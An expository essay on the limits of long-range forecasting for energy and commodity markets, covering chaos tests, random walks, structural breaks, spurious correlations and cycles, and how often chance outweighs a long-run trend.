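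Cecconi and colleagues reproduced the effect of scale in a model with 5 slow variables and 50 fast ones. The fast variables moved ten times as quickly as the slow ones but were 20 to 100 times smaller. The whole system had a dimension of about 10, but this fell to about 3 when the tolerance was coarse enough to ignore the fast variables. By the formula alone, that reduces the record needed for a 10% match from 10 billion observations to 1,000. Errors in the slow variables should also grow about ten times more slowly, so the forecast lasts longer.

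### Paths and statistics

A forecaster who cannot predict a system's path may still be able to predict its statistics. When r is 4, for example, about a fifth of the logistic map's values are above 0.9 for almost any starting value. A forecaster working from a rounded starting value cannot tell whether the hundredth value will be above 0.9, but can correctly put the chance at about one in five.

Lorenz's 1975 paper separates predicting the order in which events will occur from predicting how a system's statistics would respond to a change. One can ask what doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would do to the climate without knowing whether it will double. This is close to the distinction between a forecast and a projection.

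Averaging over longer periods can help, but it does not remove the limit on prediction, because averages of a series that never repeats do not repeat either. Lorenz thought yearly averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages 20 years ahead but not a hundred. How far ahead one can predict depends on the slowest-changing parts of the system, such as the temperature of the sea surface.

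Past statistics can also mislead when a system's statistics stay the same for a long time and then switch to a different set. Lorenz called such systems almost intransitive and mentioned ice ages as a possible case. Between switches, the near future is easy to predict because it resembles the recent past, but even a long record from such a period contains little information about the other set. The oil price may behave like this, since its volatility changed between the three periods that Dvir and Rogoff identified.

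In *Human Unpredictability Is Overrated*, Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, agrees that nobody can accurately predict societies far ahead, but he attributes this to chaos rather than free will. He notes that although nobody can predict which Americans will die by suicide this year, the national total can be predicted to within a small margin.

*Fireside Friday* (2021), a post on the history blog ACOUP, objects that people are not interchangeable the way gas molecules are. On energy use, Turchin and ACOUP both have a point. One household's heating is much like another's, so replacing a thousand households with a thousand others would barely change the total. But a few ministers can impose an oil embargo, and replacing them might prevent it. Turchin's example also covers only a single year, and a national rate can change a great deal in 25 years.

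### Which resource totals resemble tides

The daily and yearly cycles of electricity demand come closest to returning to an earlier state. The Earth's rotation and orbit drive much of the need for light, heat and cooling, and their timing will be the same in 2050. A forecaster can confidently predict that Sacramento will use more power for cooling on July afternoons than on April nights. The height of the peak is harder to predict because it depends on how many people live there and what machines they own.

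A country's total energy use depends largely on a few slowly changing quantities, such as the numbers of people, buildings, vehicles and factories, while most day-to-day choices are small and roughly cancel out. This makes it somewhat predictable, like the tides, but those quantities don't follow a regular cycle like the Moon's orbit. Over 25 years, people replace many of their machines, and new laws and prices influence what they buy. The comparison with the tides is therefore useful for perhaps a decade and much weaker after that.

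Some quantities that change slowly can be predicted further ahead. Everyone who will be over 30 in 2055 was born by 2025, so a forecaster can estimate the number of older adults fairly well, apart from migration and unexpected changes in death rates. The amount of energy each of them will use is much harder to estimate.

Oil prices look more like the weather. The calculation for slow variables works only if the fast movements are comparatively small, and in oil prices they are not. A price averaged over many years should be steadier than a single year's price, but it can still move to a new level and stay there.

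A total can also be hard to project even when it depends on very few quantities. Most of the error in the US Water Resources Council's projection for 2000 came from two quantities, the amount of electricity and the gallons of water needed per kilowatt-hour.

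## Whether resource use is chaotic, random or subject to sudden shifts

Power plants' water use per kilowatt-hour fell and stayed lower, a structural break. Other quantities may follow a random walk, and some economists believe commodity prices are chaotic. A forecaster needs to know which description fits because each process leads to a different pattern of errors.

A chaotic series, such as one from the logistic map, allows good short-range forecasts. In a random walk, even the next step is unpredictable, so a forecaster can offer only a range that widens the further ahead the forecast goes. After a structural break, a model fitted to older data can miss in the same direction year after year.

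### How researchers test for chaos

Researchers testing for chaos have to work from a single series, such as the daily price of oil, without the equations behind it. They first group successive values into points. With three values per point, prices of 50, 52, 51 and 55 give (50, 52, 51) and (52, 51, 55). The number of values per point is the *embedding dimension*. If a rule with few active quantities produced the series, the points trace the shape of its attractor once the embedding dimension is large enough. It may need to be about twice the number of active quantities.

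The *correlation dimension* describes how fully that shape fills the space around it. Researchers count the share of all pairs of points that lie within a distance ε of each other, and then shrink ε:

share of close pairs ≈ constant × ε^D

The dimension D is 2 if halving the distance ε cuts the share of pairs of points within that distance to a quarter, and 3 if it cuts the share to an eighth. Researchers then repeat the count with more values per point. For a chaotic series with few active variables, D stops rising, and Chatrath, Adrangi and Dhanda (2002), in *Are commodity prices chaotic?*, look for a value well below 10. For a random series, D keeps rising because random points fill whatever space they have. The formula is exact only as ε approaches zero, but a finite record has hardly any pairs of points that close together. *Grassberger-Procaccia algorithm*, a reference article on the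 method, therefore calls the estimate "an inherently ill-posed problem".

Another test estimates the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which small differences grow. Researchers find points in the series that are close together and measure how fast the paths that follow them diverge. A positive exponent suggests chaos.

Random noise can pass both tests. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, describe noise in which slow swings are larger than fast ones. If the strength of the swings falls with frequency at a logarithmic slope a, between 1 and 3, the test gives a dimension of

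D = 2 / (a − 1)

A random walk has a slope of about 2, so the test can give it a dimension of 2, as if two quantities governed it. The error arises because the test counts neighbouring values as evidence that the system has returned to an earlier state, when they are close only because little time has passed between them.

Provenzale and colleagues also generated 4,000 values of a noise that does settle around an average, and estimated its dimension at about 2.5. When they added large random jumps up and down to plain noise, the estimate was 2.7, so a series with structural breaks can look chaotic too. Longer records raise these estimates, but only slowly. For some noises, the false result can persist in a record of any length. Theiler (1991) examined this observation in *Some comments on the correlation dimension of 1/f^α noise*.

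The Lyapunov exponent has a similar weakness, since random steps also drive neighbouring points apart. *"Butterfly Effect" vs Chaos in Energy Futures Markets* (2016) warns that two popular ways of calculating it, the Rosenstein and Wolf methods, may give positive values for purely random series.

Researchers can guard against such mistakes by making randomised copies of the series that keep only some of its properties, such as the strength of its slow and fast swings. If the copies have the same dimension as the original, the dimension is no evidence of chaos. If the dimensions differ, the researchers can rule out the kind of noise they imitated, but a more complicated kind may still explain the series.

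### Split results for commodity prices

Chatrath and colleagues tested for chaos in soybean, corn, wheat and cotton futures prices (prices agreed now for later delivery) from the late 1960s to the mid-1990s. Large price changes tended to follow large ones, so the changes were not independent, but the dimensions were generally too high for chaos involving only a few variables. A model in which volatility changes over time explained much of the pattern. John Barkoulas and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about crude oil in *A Metric and Topological Analysis of Determinism* (2012). The dimension never settled, small differences did not grow exponentially, and the price did not return to earlier states in the way a chaotic system should.

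Wei and Leuthold (1998), in *Long Agricultural Futures Prices*, had reported the opposite. They studied six farm futures from 1974 to 1995 and found chaos in corn, soybeans, wheat, hogs and coffee, but not in sugar. Chatrath and colleagues also studied three of those crops, over much of the same period.

The two teams prepared their data differently. Chatrath and colleagues adjusted prices for the seasons and for the approach of the delivery date, because a leftover seasonal cycle can look like a deterministic rule. Wei and Leuthold used unfiltered price changes, because filters can erase or distort a chaotic pattern. Both concerns are reasonable, but if the result depends on a choice that researchers make before the test, the test is weak evidence for or against chaos.

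Results for natural gas conflict as well. One study found no significant evidence of chaos in futures prices from 1990 to 1996, but another, with data extending to 2005, found it. Mastroeni and Vellucci (2016), in *"Chaos" in energy and commodity markets*, found positive exponents for all ten futures they tested, including natural gas, heating oil, gold and corn. They used Rosenstein's method, one of the two that can give a false positive for chaos when applied to noise, but they also ran a separate test of determinism. A random walk scores 0 on this test and a deterministic system scores 1. Their ten series scored between 0.81 and 0.93.

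Six years later the same two economists were more cautious. In *Replication in Energy Markets* (2022), Mastroeni and Vellucci treated the conflicting studies as a replication problem and blamed part of it on misuse of the tools. They consider the term "chaos tests" inappropriate because a positive exponent shows only one of the three properties in a widely accepted definition of chaos. Their new exponents were −0.78 for copper, −0.68 for crude oil and 0.14 for natural gas. By the usual standard only natural gas would be chaotic, yet it scored just 0.22 on a different measure of determinism. They concluded that chaos and noise coexist in energy prices, and that the noise is too large to ignore.

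That conclusion is plausible but hard to refute, since every real price contains some noise. Prices may also be chaotic for part of the time. In *The US oil spot market*, Dakhlaoui and Aloui report temporary chaos in American crude oil prices during shocks, but no lasting chaos. However, shocks usually bring large jumps, and the noise that Provenzale and colleagues studied had random jumps and a low dimension without being chaotic.

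This dispute matters little for projections over decades. If the 2016 exponent for natural gas, 0.085 a day, is right, an error of 1% would grow to 20% in about 35 trading days. Searching past data for days that resemble today's market would not extend that horizon much. *Replication in Energy Markets* lists embedding dimensions of 10 to 14 for oil, heating oil and gas futures, which suggests at least five or so active quantities. With five, finding even a 10% match would take 100,000 trading days on average, or about 400 years. Chaos in daily prices could help a trader for a few days or weeks, but it would not help someone plan a power station.

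### Stocks, fish and energy use

Tests on prices reveal little about the quantities people use, which change much more slowly. Researchers are drawn to prices because markets record them every day.

*Complexity, Chaos, and the Duffing-Oscillator Model* (2013) does test a quantity, the amount of wheat in storage. The paper concludes that the series is more than correlated noise because its correlation dimension differed from that of 100 scrambled copies. This is some evidence of a non-linear process, but noise can be non-linear too. Stored wheat is also a buffer between harvests and sales, so it may fluctuate quite differently from the amount people eat.

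Wild populations are better evidence that a quantity can be chaotic. In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) found signs of chaos in about a third of 172 records of animal and plankton numbers. They first tested six detection methods on artificial data that they knew to be chaotic or not. Rosenstein's method, which estimates the Lyapunov exponent directly, classed about two-thirds of the non-chaotic series as chaotic. Their preferred method did so for only 4%, though it missed 29% of the chaotic ones.

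Earlier surveys had found much less chaos, partly because they used models in which next year's population depends only on this year's. Rogers and colleagues also found chaos in less than 10% of the records when they used such models. Chaos was also harder to detect in short records. When the researchers cut every record to 30 observations, 24 of the 58 chaotic populations were no longer classified as chaotic, according to Physics Today's *Ecology is more chaotic than previously thought* (2022).

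About 29% of the fish populations appeared chaotic. This result concerns resource supply, since people catch fish. A fishery that tries to keep its stock at a stable level may find that no such level exists, although it could still use forecasts for the next season or two.

The result does not carry over easily to energy use. Chaos was most common in plankton and insects, which reproduce quickly, and least common in birds and mammals. If anything, furnaces and power stations resemble the long-lived species, but that is only an analogy. Testing energy use directly is difficult because calculating the exponent precisely takes 10,000 or more observations, according to *Spatio-temporal pattern formation of living organisms at the edge of chaos*, and there are only 76 yearly energy figures from 1950 to 2025. Fewer observations are enough to estimate whether the exponent is positive, so a test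 is possible, but failing to find chaos would be only weak evidence that it is absent.

### Why short records cannot settle the random walk

Economists test for a random walk by estimating how much of a shock carries over from one year to the next:

next value = constant + φ × present value + random step

If φ is 1, a shock never fades and the series is a random walk. Economists say such a series has a *unit root*. If φ is 0.95, the series returns slowly to an average, and half of any shock has faded after about 13.5 years.

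There is good reason to expect prices to behave like a random walk. Hendry (2005), in *Unpredictability and the Foundations of Economic Forecasting*, points out that anyone who could accurately forecast changes in commodity prices would have a "money machine", and that using it would alter the prices. If traders knew oil would cost far more next month, they would buy it now and push up today's price. This reasoning does not apply to energy use, because nobody can buy this year's energy use and resell it in a year when use is higher.

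Hamilton's tests and those of Alquist, Kilian and Vigfusson gave different results on whether oil prices follow a random walk. This is less surprising given that a random walk is hard to rule out from a short record. With 75 yearly steps, one standard version of the test, by the statisticians Dickey and Fuller, rejects a random walk only if the estimate of φ is below about 0.82. A series whose true φ is 0.95 will usually produce a higher estimate, so the test will usually fail to reject a random walk even though the series is not one. Monthly figures hardly help, because they cover the same number of years and so give no more time for shocks to fade.

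Yet the difference between a φ of 0.95 and a φ of 1 matters a great deal over 25 years. For a fuel price with a volatility of 20%, one standard deviation after 25 years is a factor of 2.7 if the price follows a random walk (φ = 1), but only about 1.9 if φ is 0.95. A planner has to choose between these ranges, and the data give little basis for doing so.

Other processes can also look like a random walk. Wei and Leuthold cite an experiment in which a unit-root test could not reject a random walk for a series from the logistic map, which contains no randomness. A single break can also make the test give the wrong result. Suppose a quantity stays at 100 for 20 years, then drops to 80 for another 20. Fitting the equation to those 40 years gives a φ of 0.95. If random yearly variation with a standard deviation of 2 is added, φ is still about 0.91, even though none of that variation carries over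 to the next year.

The growth of American energy use is a cruder but more informative test. Use grew by roughly 3.6% a year in the two decades before 1972 but fell by 0.1% a year from 2000 to 2025. If energy use were a random walk with a fixed drift and a volatility of 2%, the average growth rates of two such periods would typically differ by about 0.6 percentage points. The actual difference was six times that, and it would still be four times the typical difference if volatility were 3%. Choosing the periods after seeing the data exaggerates the contrast somewhat, but a fixed drift still describes energy use poorly, and the drift either shifted suddenly or kept varying at random.

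British carbon dioxide emissions, which come largely from burning fuel, have also gone through long phases. Hendry (2017), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*, shows that emissions per person rose considerably until 1916, fluctuated widely until 1950 and have fallen sharply since 1970. A forecast based on the average of any one phase would have been wrong in the next.

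### Clements and Hendry's theory of forecast failure

Michael Clements and David Hendry built a theory of forecasting around sudden shifts. In *Economic Forecasting in a Changing World* (2008), they define forecast failure as significantly lower accuracy than the model's past record would lead one to expect. A volatile price may be hard to forecast without any failure in this sense, because the model's past errors were large too.

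They argue that most failures come from *location shifts*, which are changes in the average around which a quantity moves. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If nothing changes, even a model with missing variables or poor estimates will on average forecast about as well as it fitted the past.
2. A sudden drop in accuracy therefore requires some change in the economy.
3. Changes that leave the averages alone do little damage to forecasts.
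4. Changes in the averages do a lot, because most forecasting models keep predicting a return to the old average.

Clements and Hendry illustrated the third step, which is the surprising one, with a simulation of two linked variables. They changed all the parameters by 30 to 100 times the standard deviation of the random errors, but in a way that kept the long-run averages the same. The series looked almost unchanged. When they instead moved the averages by only three standard deviations, the series changed drastically.

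An example shows why the fourth step leads to repeated errors. Suppose a quantity stays at 100 for a long time and then falls permanently to 80. One forecaster uses a model in which half of any gap from 100 closes each year. Another uses a persistence forecast, which repeats the latest value.

| Year after the fall | Actual value | Model's forecast | Model's error | Persistence forecast | Persistence error |
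|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 |
| 4 | 80 | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0 |

Both forecasts miss the fall. After that, the persistence forecast is right, while the model's forecast is 10 too high every year until someone changes the model. Its forecast for 25 years ahead is even worse, at 20 too high, because in the model almost the whole gap closes within a decade. If the quantity had returned to 100 in the second year, the model's forecast would have been closer than the persistence forecast.

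Clements and Hendry take their real example from Britain, where a change in the law in 1984 introduced current accounts that paid interest, so people held more money in them. A model that had worked for almost a decade left out this interest and predicted that the amount of money, adjusted for inflation, would fall. Instead, the amount rose faster than ever before, and almost every outcome was outside the model's 95% range. The same model, rewritten to predict from recent changes rather than levels, had no persistent bias. No test on data from before 1984 could have revealed the problem, because the structure that the model assumed was constant did not change until then.

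Some resource forecasts have the same weakness. Like the model in the table, the oil forecasters John Kay describes kept predicting a return to the old average. The theory also fits EIA's repeated overestimates of energy use since 2005, although EIA's assumption that laws would stay the same could explain those too. It also helps explain why persistence forecasts were more accurate than EIA's central case for more than half the quantities Kaack and colleagues tested.

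Repeated errors also help to distinguish a location shift from bad luck. If the years in a series prone to extreme values are independent, a very low year is about as likely to be followed by a high one as by another low one. Hendry recalls investment managers who complained during the 2008 financial crisis of several extreme events in a row. Such a run would be very unlikely if the average had stayed the same, but is ordinary once the average has moved.

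One remedy is to adjust each forecast by the model's latest error. In the example, the model was 20 too high in the first year, so the forecaster subtracts 20 from its next forecast of 90 and gets 70, which is 10 too low. The uncorrected forecast of 90 was 10 too high, so the following year the forecaster subtracts 10 from 90 and gets 80, which is right. The corrected forecasts have less bias because they recover quickly, but more scatter because they also react to every random fluctuation.

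Clements and Hendry do not claim to predict the shifts. Their remedies help people who forecast repeatedly much more than someone who must decide now whether to build a power station. For example, in a study of forecasts by Norway's central bank, the bank's own model did best over 12 quarters, and a simple method that reacts strongly to recent changes did worst. When the researchers split the same period into three shorter ones and made new forecasts for each, the simple method did best.

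The extra scatter can grow very large over decades, especially when the growth rate shifts, as it did for American energy use. Projecting last year's growth instead of the old average can also produce large errors. If a cold winter had raised that growth by two percentage points, a 25-year projection would be about 64% too high.

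## How chance produces false trends, cycles and correlations

Random events can mislead a forecaster even when the data cover decades. They can add up to a steady trend, a regular cycle or a close link between two quantities, none of which has to continue. Statisticians worked out how this happens by making series from cards, lottery numbers and computer-generated noise, and analysing them as if they were economic data.

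### Cycles from moving averages

In the 1920s the economist Henry Moore believed that business cycles always lasted eight years. *Beyond Random Causes* recounts that researchers at the Moscow Conjuncture Institute, including Nikolai Kondratiev, were studying harmonic analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves. Their colleague Eugen Slutzky wondered whether chance alone could produce such waves.

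In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (1937), the English version of a 1927 paper, Slutzky took the last digits of numbers drawn in a government lottery and added them ten at a time, the first through the tenth, then the second through the eleventh, and so on. He plotted part of the resulting series beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two rose and fell in much the same way. He chose which part to show, so the close match proves little, but waves appeared throughout the series.

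The first 20 digits of π, which behave much like random numbers, show the same effect:

3 1 4 1 5 9 2 6 5 3 5 8 9 7 9 3 2 3 8 4

Averaging them five at a time gives:

2.8, 4.0, 4.2, 4.6, 5.4, 5.0, 4.2, 5.4, 6.0, 6.4, 7.6, 7.2, 6.0, 4.8, 5.0, 4.0

The digits jump about, but the averages rise from 2.8 to 7.6 and then fall to 4.0, like a boom and a slump. Each average shares four of its five digits with the one before, so the two can differ by at most 1.8. A few high digits in a row keep the averages high until those digits drop out of the calculation.

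Neighbouring sums in Slutzky's series share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9. The correlation falls by 0.1 with each further step. Sums ten or more places apart share no digits, so one cannot be used to predict the other, however regular the waves look.

When Slutzky summed the series a second time and ignored small ripples, the lengths of the waves varied by 48.6% around their average. The figure for 93 real business cycles in 12 countries was 47.0%. Six waves in a row had nearly the same length before that regularity broke down and a different one replaced it. Someone with data on only those six waves would have confidently expected a seventh of similar length.

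Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, distinguishes two readings of this result. On the "statistical" reading, analysts create false waves when they smooth their data. On the "real" reading, the waves arise because chance events add up in the economy itself. Slutzky's example is a crop, whose size depends on many days of rain. A reservoir's level similarly depends on months of rain. A low level is real and may leave people short of water, but nobody can use past low levels to predict when the next will come.

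### Correlations between unrelated series

Between 1866 and 1911, the share of English marriages that took place in the Church of England fell, and so did the death rate. In *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, Yule (1926) found a correlation of 0.95 between them. By the usual test, the odds against so strong a correlation arising by chance were many millions to one, yet he considered it absurd to suppose that either caused the other.

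The usual test assumes that each year's figures are independent of the previous year's. But both series fell fairly steadily, so the 46 years provided much less evidence than 46 independent observations would. Any two series that each move mostly in one direction over the same period will have a correlation near 1 or −1, whatever drives them.

Yule tested this with numbers he drew at random from packs of cards and a bag of counters. He used some as they were and took running totals of others to make random walks. He also made smoother series, in which the steps changed only gradually. For each type of series, he calculated 600 correlations between unrelated stretches of ten values.

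| Type of series | Correlations above 0.8 or below −0.8 |
|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 0.7% |
| Random walks | 12% |
| Smoother series | 58% |

Yule concluded that the smoother series tend to produce nonsense correlations, while plain random walks do "not tend definitely to mislead". Longer random walks are more misleading than he thought. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated pairs of unrelated random walks by computer, with 50 values in each walk. A test that should find a false link in 5% of pairs found one in 76%. When they used five unrelated walks to explain a sixth, the test found a link in 96% of cases.

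Collecting more data does not solve the problem. The correlation between two independent sets of random numbers shrinks towards zero as the sets get longer, but Johansen (2007), in *Correlation, regression, and cointegration of nonstationary economic time series*, notes that the correlation between some nonstationary series never seems to settle on a value.

The economist Bennett McCallum thinks the danger is overstated. In *Is the Spurious Regression Problem Spurious?*, he points out that when a link is false, each error of the fitted equation usually closely resembles the one before. A conscientious researcher would notice this and correct for it, and in McCallum's simulations the correction brought the rate of false findings close to the rate the test is designed to allow.

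Researchers can check for this sign with the Durbin-Watson statistic, which is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated and near 0 when they are very alike. It averaged 0.32 in Granger and Newbold's pairs of random walks. McCallum's defence is sound for researchers who act on the warning, but Granger and Newbold wrote their paper because respected journals kept publishing equations with very low values. In *Spurious regressions with stationary series*, Granger, Hyung and Jeon found similar false links between series that, unlike random walks, return to an average, but slowly.

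### Trends in a random walk without drift

An even split of the lead between heads and tails is the least likely outcome of a fair coin-tossing game, although most people would expect each side to lead about half the time. *Probability of Long Leads* (Maclachlan, 2011) gives a probability of 0.176 that heads leads throughout a game of 20 tosses. The probability is the same for tails, so one side leads from beginning to end in more than a third of such games.

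This happens because only chance can reverse an early rise or fall. According to LibreTexts' *Arc Sine Laws*, half of all such walks never return to their starting value in the second half of the record. If a fuel price had followed a driftless walk from 1950 to 2025, there would be an even chance that it had stayed on one side of its 1950 level since about 1988.

Collecting data more often does not prevent these long leads. The CFA Institute calculates that if someone tossed a coin every second for a year, there would be a 10% chance that the lead between heads and tails changed for the last time within the first nine days.

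In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang found that a straight line accounts for about 44% of the variation in a random walk that has no trend, regardless of how long the record is. The usual tests for a trend are strongly biased towards finding one in such data.

### A cycle from removing a straight line

Analysts looking for cycles often fit a straight line to the data and study the deviations from it. If the series is a random walk, removing the trend this way creates a false cycle. Nelson and Kang (1981), in *Spurious Periodicity in Inappropriately Detrended Time Series*, calculated that the strongest apparent cycle lasts 0.83 times as long as the record. A 60-year record would therefore seem to contain a 50-year cycle, and a 120-year record a 100-year one.

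The cycle comes from the way analysts fit the line. The standard method, least squares, makes the deviations from the line add up to zero and have no overall slope. The walk therefore has to cross the line at least twice. If it crossed only once, from below to above, the deviations would still slope upwards and a steeper line would fit better. Because a random walk tends to stay on one side for long stretches, it often starts above the line, spends the middle of the record below it and ends above it, or the reverse, which looks like roughly one cycle.

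Many economists remove trends with the Hodrick-Prescott filter, which draws a smooth, flexible curve through the data. *Detrending, Stylized Facts and The Business Cycle* (1991) shows that using this filter mechanically can also lead researchers to report cycles that do not exist.

The length of a false cycle of this sort depends on the length of the record, so an analyst can detect it by repeating the calculation on half the data. The false 100-year cycle would shrink to 50 years. A real 50-year cycle in a 120-year record should still last about 50 years in either half, although 60 years is a short time to measure it.

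### Starr's straight lines

Some patterns that fail did not arise by chance. Chauncey Starr plotted American energy use against economic output after the Second World War and found that the points lay close to a straight line. He assumed that the line would continue and that output would keep growing at its past rate. Craig and colleagues report that economic growth slowed instead, and that the relationship no longer held after 1973.

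Yule's warning applies to Starr's evidence, since almost any two growing series lie close to a line when plotted against each other. But there are better reasons to think the link between energy use and output was real. Factories, vehicles and buildings need energy to produce most of what an economy sells. The link also held worldwide. A US National Academies energy study found that world energy use grew by 5.1% a year from 1960 to 1973, almost exactly as fast as world output. And energy use and output tend to fall together in recessions, as they did in 2020, which we would not expect if they were unrelated.

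The same study warned against assuming that energy use and output always move in proportion. The National Academies explain that the energy needed for a given task depends on prices and technology. The link between energy use and output was therefore a real pattern, not a product of chance, and it ended in a structural break when the conditions behind it changed.

Starr's projection that half of American energy would go to generating electricity by 2000 is a similar case. The share was about 23% in 1970 and had to grow by 2.6% a year to reach half. It grew by only about 1.2% a year and reached 33%.

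Craig and colleagues criticise Starr for ignoring the ceiling of 100%, but including that ceiling alone would hardly have improved his projection. If the share had followed an S-shaped curve that started at 23%, initially grew by 2.6% a year and levelled off at 100%, it would still have reached about 45% in 2000. With a ceiling of 50%, it would have reached about 39%. Starr needed a reason why growth would slow, such as the cost of electricity, but his analysis had no economic component. The trend was real and has not reversed, but its rate changed.

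Extrapolating a trend is still a reasonable way to start. Craig and colleagues cite a comparison of American utilities' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, in which elaborate statistical models did no better than trend lines and judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions by experts on politics and economics, and Nikiforuk reports that the experts did much worse than equations that assumed business as usual. But the utility comparison covers only a decade, and a trend is more likely to end over 25 years.

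### Marchetti's clock and commodity supercycles

Marchetti projected the shares of different fuels with S-shaped curves. When one fuel replaces another along such a curve, its share f follows a straight line on a suitable scale:

ln(f / (1 − f)) = a + b × t

Here t is time, a sets the starting share and b is the speed of replacement. If b is 0.044 a year, a fuel takes about 100 years to grow from 10% of the market to 90%.

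The best defence of these curves is that mines, pipelines and engines last for decades, so a new fuel can only replace an old one gradually, as coal replaced wood. The formula also avoids Starr's mistake, because it can never give a share above 100%.

But the projections are very sensitive to b, which is hard to estimate while a fuel is new. A fuel with a 2% share would reach 14% after 30 years if b were 0.07 and 29% if b were 0.10. The formula also assumes that whatever favours the new fuel will continue to favour it, which was not true of nuclear power.

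Coal's replacement of wood was a real pattern that came to an end. Marchetti's larger claim, that energy sources replace one another on a schedule, rested on only a few past replacements, each with its own causes, so the schedule probably never existed.

Some analysts think commodity prices move in *supercycles*, which are swings lasting several decades around a long-run trend. Their explanation is plausible. When a large country industrialises, as China did rapidly after 2000, it needs far more copper and iron than existing mines can supply. Opening a mine can take a decade or more, so prices stay high for years. When the new mines open, often as demand is slowing, prices fall.

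This explains individual booms but not why they would come at regular intervals, since no rule determines when the next large country will industrialise. The statistical evidence for regularity is also weak. Analysts often isolate supercycles with a filter that keeps only slow swings, such as those lasting 20 to 70 years, but the same filter will produce swings of that length from a random walk. A 150-year record holds only three or four swings of 40 to 50 years, while Slutzky got six nearly equal waves from lottery numbers. The regular cycle may therefore never have existed, even though the booms were real.

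### Checks that expose a false pattern

Granger and Newbold recommend *differencing*, which means replacing each value with its change since the previous one. When they did this to their random walks, the test found false links in only 2% to 10% of cases. They also describe a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962, in which an equation based on the money supply and on government and other independent spending seemed to explain 99% of the variation in consumption. When the equation was fitted to yearly changes instead, it explained essentially none of the variation.

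Differencing can also hide a real link. If drivers respond to expensive petrol only when they next buy a car, this year's change in price may be only weakly correlated with this year's change in petrol use. Granger and Newbold therefore suggest fitting both the levels and the changes, and comparing the results.

The volatility of yearly changes also affects how strong a trend must be to be distinguishable from chance. For a random walk, the uncertainty in the average yearly change is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years. If a fuel price has a volatility of 20%, the uncertainty over 50 years is 2.8 percentage points. The price would have to grow by about twice that uncertainty, or 5.7% a year, for the trend to be clear, which amounts to a roughly 17-fold rise in total. Energy use with a volatility of 2% would need to grow by only about 0.6% a year, or by a third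 in total, over the same period. A long-run trend in energy use is therefore much easier to confirm than one in prices.

Forecasters can also test their method on simulated series that contain no pattern. Someone who finds a 40-year cycle in copper prices could generate 1,000 random walks with the same volatility, remove the trend from each in the same way and count how many show an equally strong cycle. If 300 do, the copper cycle is not good evidence of a real cycle. The simulation has to copy every choice the analyst made, including the filter and starting year. Otherwise the copper cycle will look more unusual than it is.

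*Holding back data* means fitting a pattern to the earlier part of a record and testing it on the rest. Checking only the direction of a trend is a weak test, because a false upward trend in a driftless random walk will seem to continue half the time. A stricter test compares the trend's forecast with a persistence forecast, which assumes no change. In a driftless random walk, extending the average growth of the past 25 years over the next 25 typically produces an error about 41% larger than that of a persistence forecast.

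This check would probably not have prevented Starr's error. A line fitted to the first half of his data on energy and output would have predicted the second half well, because the link broke only after his record ended.

Patterns like Starr's need a stated mechanism and a limit, the point at which that mechanism stops applying. The California analysts who counted air conditioners had both. Their limit was not certain, since people might have built larger houses or kept them cooler, but Craig and colleagues report that total electricity use for home air conditioning changed little from 1975 to 1999.

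## Why short-run exceptions to a long-run trend are common

A trend with a sound mechanism behind it can still seem to fail for ten years or more. If a series has large yearly swings and only a small drift, chance will often move it against that drift. An *exception* here is a period in which a price or quantity ends lower than it began despite an upward drift, or the reverse.

### How often chance outweighs the drift

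Suppose the logarithm of a price follows a random walk with drift μ and volatility σ. The chance of an exception over n years follows in four steps:

1. The drift moves the logarithm by μ × n.
2. The random parts of the yearly steps are independent, so their variances add up, and their total has a standard deviation of σ × √n.
3. An exception occurs when this random total points against the drift and is larger than it. The total must therefore be at least |μ| × √n / σ standard deviations in the wrong direction.
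4. If the total has a normal distribution, the chance of this is

chance of an exception = Φ(−|μ| × √n / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

A price that falls by 1% a year on average, with a volatility of 20%, has a 44% chance of being higher after ten years. The drift over that period adds up to 10%, but one standard deviation of the random steps is 63% (both in logarithms), so the drift is only 0.16 standard deviations. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a quantity that grows by 2.5% a year with a volatility of 2%.

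| Years | Chance that the falling price rises | Chance that the growing quantity falls |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 11% |
| 2 | 47% | 4% |
| 5 | 46% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 44% | 0.004% |
| 25 | 40% | practically none |
| 100 | 31% | practically none |

On average, the price would rise in four or five of the ten decades in a century, and the chance that it would fall in all ten is about 0.3%. A period would have to last about 660 years for the chance of an exception to the long-run trend to drop to 10%, compared with little more than a year for the quantity. The price's ratio of drift to volatility is 1/25 of the quantity's, and the required period depends on the inverse square of that ratio, so it is 625 times longer for the price.

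Those volatilities are only illustrative. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) estimates drift and volatility for the costs of dozens of technologies. The cost of primary aluminium fell by about 2% a year over four decades, with a volatility of 8%. By the formula, the cost would rise in about 40% of years and 21% of decades. Transistors became cheaper by about 39% a year, with a volatility of 24%, so their cost would rise in only 2% of years. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, so their sample makes trends look more reliable than they are for resources in general.

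The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the drift. Forecasters have to estimate it from a limited record, and any error in the estimate accumulates every year. Farmer and Lafond show that when the drift is estimated from m yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error grows with n + n²/m rather than with n. With the growing quantity's drift and volatility estimated from 20 years of data, the chance of a fall over the next ten years would be about 0.2%, or about 50 times the chance in the table. Even that figure assumes a constant drift, and the drift of American energy use was not constant.

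### Shocks that fade and shocks that build

Some economists expect prices to return to a trend line. Suppose 95% of any gap between a falling price and its trend line carries over to the next year. If the price starts at a typical distance from the line, the chance of an exception over ten years is 43%, almost the same as for a random walk. Over a century, the chance is 13%, compared with 31% for a random walk. Reversion to the trend therefore makes prices more predictable over the very long run, but hardly more predictable over a decade.

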